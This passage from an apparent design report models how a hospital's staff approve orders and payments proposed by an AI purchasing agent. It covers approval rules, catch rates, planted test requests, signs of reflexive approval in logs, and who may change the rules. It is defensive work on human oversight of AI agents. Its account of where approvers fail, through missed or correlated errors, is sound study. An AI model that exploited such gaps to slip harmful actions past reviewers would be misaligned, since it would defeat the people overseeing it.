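| Harmful requests a day | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Approval threshold | None | One approval | Three approvals from a panel of five |
| Quorum | None | None | Rejection quorum of one |
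| Window | Two hours to cancel | Two working days, with a new approver every two hours | Four working hours |
| Default outcome | Order goes out | Hold, then refuse | Refuse |

No class has a participation quorum, so a refusal can never help a request pass. A payment runs only when all five approvers have answered or the window has closed, which gives a late refusal time to count. A changed order that a ward marks as urgent goes to a buyer on call. If the buyer doesn't answer, the agent orders one day's supply from a contract supplier. The agent cannot mark an order as urgent.

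The expected results depend on how accurately the approvers judge requests. The 75.8% catch rate of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers is probably too high to assume, because half of the requests they saw were harmful, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a simulated baggage check in which misses rose fourfold when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 1%. The hospital therefore assumes a catch rate of 60% and a false refusal rate of 6%. Such approvers are about as good as the volunteers at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but more inclined to approve.

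The hospital also assumes that each approver answers 90% of payment requests in time, that approvers judge independently, and that a harmful payment does as much damage as 100 wrong refusals. A harmful order that someone can still cancel does as much as four. At 33 seconds per answer, the expected results for one day are:

| Class | Harmful requests passed | Harmless requests stopped | Approvers' time |
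|---|---|---|---|
| Routine orders | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Changed orders | 0.80 | 2.9 | 28 min |
| Payments | 0.02 | 2.2 | 25 min |
| Total | 1.82 | 5.1 | 53 min (0.9 hours) |

Almost half of the harmful requests get through, nearly all of them orders that someone can cancel or return. Each day, reviewing the routine orders too would catch 0.6 more harmful requests, but it would also stop 20 harmless ones and take three more hours. That would be worthwhile only if a harmful routine order did at least as much damage as 34 wrong refusals.

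The payment rule needs more calculation, because each approver can approve, refuse or stay silent. Let a be the chance that an approver approves in time and s the chance of silence. If one refusal blocks a payment, it passes with probability

10a³s² + 5a⁴s + a⁵.

For a harmful payment, a is 0.9 × 40% = 36% and s is 10%, which gives 1.9%. The next table compares this rule with the alternatives.

| Rule for the panel of five | Harmful payments passed | Harmless payments stopped | Daily cost, in wrong refusals |
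|---|---|---|---|
| Three approvals, refusals don't block | 25.1% | 2.9% | 25.3 |
| Three approvals, two refusals block | 11.5% | 4.6% | 11.9 |
| Three approvals, one refusal blocks | 1.9% | 25.0% | 4.2 |
| All five must approve | 0.6% | 56.7% | 5.7 |
| Refuse every payment | 0% | 100% | 9.0 |

The last row is a benchmark. If a panel's rule costs more than 9.0, the hospital would do better to have its staff make the payments instead of the agent.

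### Which assumptions matter

These figures are guesses until the hospital measures them. Changing them one at a time shows which ones could lead to a different rule.

| Assumption | In the design | Changed to | What the hospital should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | Below 50% | Require all five approvers to approve a payment |
| Catch rate | 60% | Below 42% | Take payments away from the agent |
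| Catch rate | 60% | Below 36% | Stop asking for approval of changed orders |
| Answers within four hours | 90% | 60% | Lengthen the payment window to eight hours |
| Correlation between approvers | 0 | 0.375 | Add an independent check on payments |
| Harmful share of payments | 10% | Below 2% | Let two refusals block a payment, not one |
| Damage from a harmful changed order | 4 wrong refusals | Above 5.6 | Require two approvals |

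The design's payment rule costs more than refusing every payment if the catch rate is below about 46%, but requiring all five approvals is still worthwhile down to about 42%. Anthropic's testers had a catch rate of 13.6%, which is below every catch-rate limit in the table. At that rate, the hospital would have no use for approvers until it improved its prompts.

When only 60% of approvers answer in time, the payment rule stops 45% of harmless payments, and the harm it does, measured in wrong refusals a day, rises from 4.2 to 7.0. If 60% of the remaining approvers answer within another four hours, the harm falls to 4.7. The longer window is worth having unless the extra delay does more harm than 2.3 wrong refusals a day.

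Correlated errors weaken the rule most. Suppose half of the harmful payments are well disguised, and each approver catches 30% of those and 90% of the rest. The average catch rate is still 60%, but the panel now passes 10.2% of harmful payments instead of 1.9%. The cost rises to 12.4, and even requiring unanimity lowers it only to 10.1, so refusing every payment would cost less. Adding approvers who look at the same screen would hardly help. Phoning the supplier, on a number already on file, provides a check that doesn't depend on the screen. If the call exposed nine in ten of the harmful payments that the panel had passed, about 1% of all harmful payments would get through.

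### Planting harmful requests

The hospital can measure most of this by planting requests that look routine but that a careful approver would see as harmful. The software never carries them out, even if the approvers accept them. Before adopting the rule, the hospital can also test all of it alongside its existing purchasing, with the agent making requests and the approvers voting while staff still place the orders.

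For payments, the most useful measure is the share of planted harmful requests that the whole panel lets through. This share already includes the effect of correlation between reviewers' errors, so the correlation doesn't have to be estimated separately. The payment rule beats refusing everything as long as the panel passes fewer than 6.75% of harmful payments.

If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n tests is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for m gives

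m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if n tests produce no misses, the miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The hospital needs 45 planted payments without a miss to put the rate below about 6.7% (3/45). For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the exact formula because it lets the user choose the confidence level.

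Even a good panel may fail this test. A panel that approves 1.9% of harmful payments has only a 42% chance of getting through 45 tests without a miss. After one miss, the hospital needs about 70 tests in total to reach the same confidence.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety specialists use the rule of three for side effects that no trial patient had, including within subgroups such as a single age group. The hospital should be equally careful with subgroups. If only ten of the 45 planted payments involve changed bank details, catching all ten is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 26% for payments of that kind.

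The hospital also has to decide in advance what counts as a miss. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 planted cases at a forensic laboratory in Houston. None produced a wrong result, which puts the error rate below about 6%. But examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a known answer, and the laboratory did not count those as errors. An approver who abstains on a planted payment hasn't caught it, so the hospital should record abstentions separately.

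Measuring one person takes longer. The number of tests needed to estimate a catch rate c to within d is about

n = 3.84 × c × (1 − c)/d².

Measuring a catch rate of 60% to within ten percentage points takes 93 tests, and measuring it to within five takes 369. If, after adoption, the hospital plants one payment and two changed orders a day, each approver answers about 1.3 of them a day, so a ten-point margin takes 14 weeks. Shorter records can mislead, because an approver with a catch rate of 60% misses three tests in a row 6.4% of the time. The chance that at least one of five such approvers misses their next three tests is 28%.

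### Making the tests realistic

The difficulty of the planted requests can affect the results more than who answers them. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied ten fake phishing emails that a healthcare organisation sent to over 19,500 employees. The least convincing email fooled 1–2% of recipients and the most convincing about 30%. A hospital that plants easy requests in March and hard ones in April would record more mistakes in April even if its approvers were just as vigilant. It should use the same mix of difficulties each time, and test a new prompt by giving it to half of the approvers while the others keep the old one.

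People can recognize a test by its artificial details. Airports project pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of real luggage to test their security staff. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), the staff at one airport detected 88% of these images. Other staff there judged that 34% of a sample looked artificial or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The detection rate may therefore partly reflect skill at spotting tests.

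The Houston laboratory had the same trouble at first. Analysts recognised planted blood samples because the handwriting on the forms was too neat to be a police officer's, so the laboratory's quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that analysts recognised only 51 of the 901 planted cases they completed by the end of 2018. In a purchasing system, reviewers could similarly recognise planted requests by their round sums or by suppliers whose records were created that morning.

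Planted requests also change the behaviour they measure. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which students searched for a letter that appeared in only 10% of displays. Planting extra displays that contained the letter made students better at finding it in the real displays. With two possible letters, the improvement depended on how often the researchers had planted each one. If tests always involved bank details, approvers would watch for those, and the measured catch rate would overstate how often they catch other kinds of harm. The tests should cover every kind of harm the hospital fears and continue after adoption, because the improvement may disappear when they stop.

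Chen and Howe tested planted items as a replacement for a second reader. Each volunteer looked for simulated tumours in half as many real images, with planted ones making up the rest of the workload. The volunteers found more tumours but also raised more false alarms, so they had become more suspicious but not clearly more perceptive. If testing made the hospital's approvers as suspicious as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, requiring two refusals to block a payment would become slightly better than requiring one, with a daily toll of 3.9 wrong refusals compared with 4.8. The effect should be weaker at the hospital, because the planted items in Chen and Howe's experiment raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, while three planted requests a day are only about 5% of what the hospital's approvers see.

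### What the approval log shows

A high approval rate by itself doesn't show whether an approver is catching harmful actions. A perfect approver would approve 96.0% of the hospital's changed orders, because 48 of the 50 are harmless. Someone with the error rates used earlier for Anthropic's testers would approve 96.6%.

The hospital can learn more from approval times, as long as it looks at their distribution. The median can be 33 seconds even when a third of the answers took two seconds. A careful reader should also spend longer on a payment with six relevant facts than on one with two, so times that never vary are suspicious even when they are long.

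The edit rate is the share of requests that an approver changes before approving, for instance by cutting an order from 500 boxes to 50. Edits are good evidence that the approver reads the requests, but a lack of edits is weaker evidence that the approver doesn't, since a better agent needs fewer corrections.

The refusal rate is similarly ambiguous. The approvers in this design should refuse about twenty changed orders a week. If that fell to nine, either the agent would have improved or the approvers would have stopped checking. Planted requests can show which happened, because their difficulty stays the same when the agent improves.

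Requests usually lapse because of problems with workload or notifications. If 90% of approvers answer in time, a payment should lapse about once every three weeks. At 60%, between two and three would lapse every day. If the lapses are concentrated among payments that somebody would probably have refused, approvers may be letting them lapse to avoid a dispute.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, turn such signs into a standard of proof. Their draft framework is for banks, but they write that it could be adapted to other fields. An institution that says a person approves every material action must support this with evidence from its own deployment:

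- how long approvals take, and how often reviewers edit or reject what the agent proposes;
- whether the prompt names the affected resource and states the consequence;
- a check on the quality of a sample of reviews;
- how many planted wrong proposals the reviewers catch, with the software blocking each one before it takes effect.

If the log shows that people approve by reflex, the framework classifies the agent as one that works alone and asks for help only when needed, whatever its settings are. A bank therefore can't claim human approval just because its software has an approval button. The framework also distinguishes between claims that an institution has only asserted, claims that it has tested itself, and claims that an independent assessor has tested.

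Hsu and colleagues don't say how quick an approval has to be to count as a reflex, and they acknowledge that any limit needs testing in practice. The planted requests are the strongest item on their list, since an approver has to notice something wrong with a disguised payment to catch it.

### What the tests cost

Testing people can damage their trust in whoever runs the tests. In *Simulated Stress* (2024), Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues surveyed 408 employees of a manufacturer that had sent fake phishing emails without warning. Employees who had clicked the link rated their stress at 5.40 out of 10, compared with 3.39 for those who had reported the email. Those who had clicked were also less confident of recognising phishing in future, and one wrote of feeling worthless within the company.

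The survey can't show how much of this stress the test caused. People who clicked also reported somewhat more stress on an ordinary working day, and only about 5% of those invited took part. Of those who gave a written opinion, 84% thought the campaign was effective.

The hospital can avoid much of the resentment by telling approvers that the tests exist, and why, without saying which requests are planted. CREST's *Phishing your staff* advises against secret campaigns because they make people feel watched. Houston's experience suggests that a test can still measure normal behaviour when people know about it. Its analysts knew about the programme, received a gift card for each planted case they identified and lost a dollar for each wrong guess, yet they recognised fewer than 6% of the planted cases. Anthropic's testers also knew they were being evaluated, and still missed most of the dangerous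 commands. Announcing the tests may keep people slightly more alert, which is welcome if the tests never stop.

People who are scored individually need protection. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. Under EU rules, airport security staff whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. This is a reasonable model once there are enough results. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) warns that repeated failures reflect both a person's lasting weaknesses and real changes in behaviour, so a run of misses doesn't prove that training has failed.

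Lecturing approvers after each miss is also unlikely to help the hospital much. In Ho and colleagues' experiment, training people at the moment they clicked reduced later failures by only about 2%, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Telling approvers what they missed is still worthwhile, but changing the prompt or the workload will probably help more.

The tests also take work. Approvers can answer three planted requests a day in under four minutes, but someone has to invent them. In *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources*, Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues point out that organisations often overlook the cost of preparing such campaigns. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like Houston's, with about 70 planted cases a month, needs at least two full-time staff. The hospital would need about 60 planted requests a month. Fake purchase requests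 are much easier to make than fake evidence, but preparing them could still take longer than the 53 minutes a day that approvers spend on real ones. Sharing the work among several agents would make it cheaper.

The software should also reveal that a request was planted as soon as everyone has answered, so that nobody phones a supplier about a cancelled delivery of ventilators. If the request names a ward, someone should tell the ward beforehand. The Houston laboratory also warns police officers in advance when their names appear on its planted cases.

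### When to change the rule, and who may change it

Before any results arrive, the hospital should write down what would make it change the rule. Otherwise, people can explain away each bad week or overreact to it.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Two planted payments pass within 20 working days | Suspend the agent's payments and let staff make them |
| Three payments lapse in a week | Name alternates or lengthen the window |
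| An audit of 400 routine orders finds four or more harmful ones | Narrow the routine class |
| The catch rate on changed orders stays below 36% over 90 tests | Improve the prompt, or drop the approval and log the orders |
| The agent gets a new model, tool or kind of access | Repeat the tests from before adoption |

The first limit balances false alarms against slow detection. A panel that passes 1.9% of harmful payments would trigger it by chance in about one month in eighteen, while one that passes 10.2%, as in the example with correlated approvers, would trigger it in about three months out of five. A single real harmful payment that gets through also deserves an investigation, even if results on the planted requests look good.

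The audit is necessary because approvers never see the routine orders. If the hospital's estimate is right, checking 20 a day should turn up about one harmful order in 20 working days. Finding four or more would be unlikely by chance and would suggest that the sorting is misclassifying harmful orders as routine.

Good test results also expire. In Hsu and colleagues' examples, a claim about an agent is valid for one month, or until the model, tools or controls change materially. A month is too short to collect 45 planted payments at one a day. The hospital could plant three a day for three weeks after a major change, but this would make its approvers unusually alert.

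Making a rule stricter should be easier than making it looser. Any approver, or the head of the office that runs the tests, should be able to suspend a class of requests immediately, with a written reason. A group from finance, the wards and the testing office should review the suspension within two working days, because missing supplies can also harm a hospital. The suspension stays in force until the group votes to end it.

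Loosening a rule should require that group's approval and fresh test results. Like a change to the panel, it should also require a delay of perhaps two weeks. The purchasing team can propose changes but shouldn't decide them alone, since it benefits when requests go through. The agent should have no access to the settings.

The testing office needs to be independent for the same reason. If the purchasing manager chose the hospital's planted requests, the easiest way to improve the catch rate would be to choose requests that are easier to catch. In Houston, the division that plants the cases is separate from the laboratory sections and reports directly to senior management.
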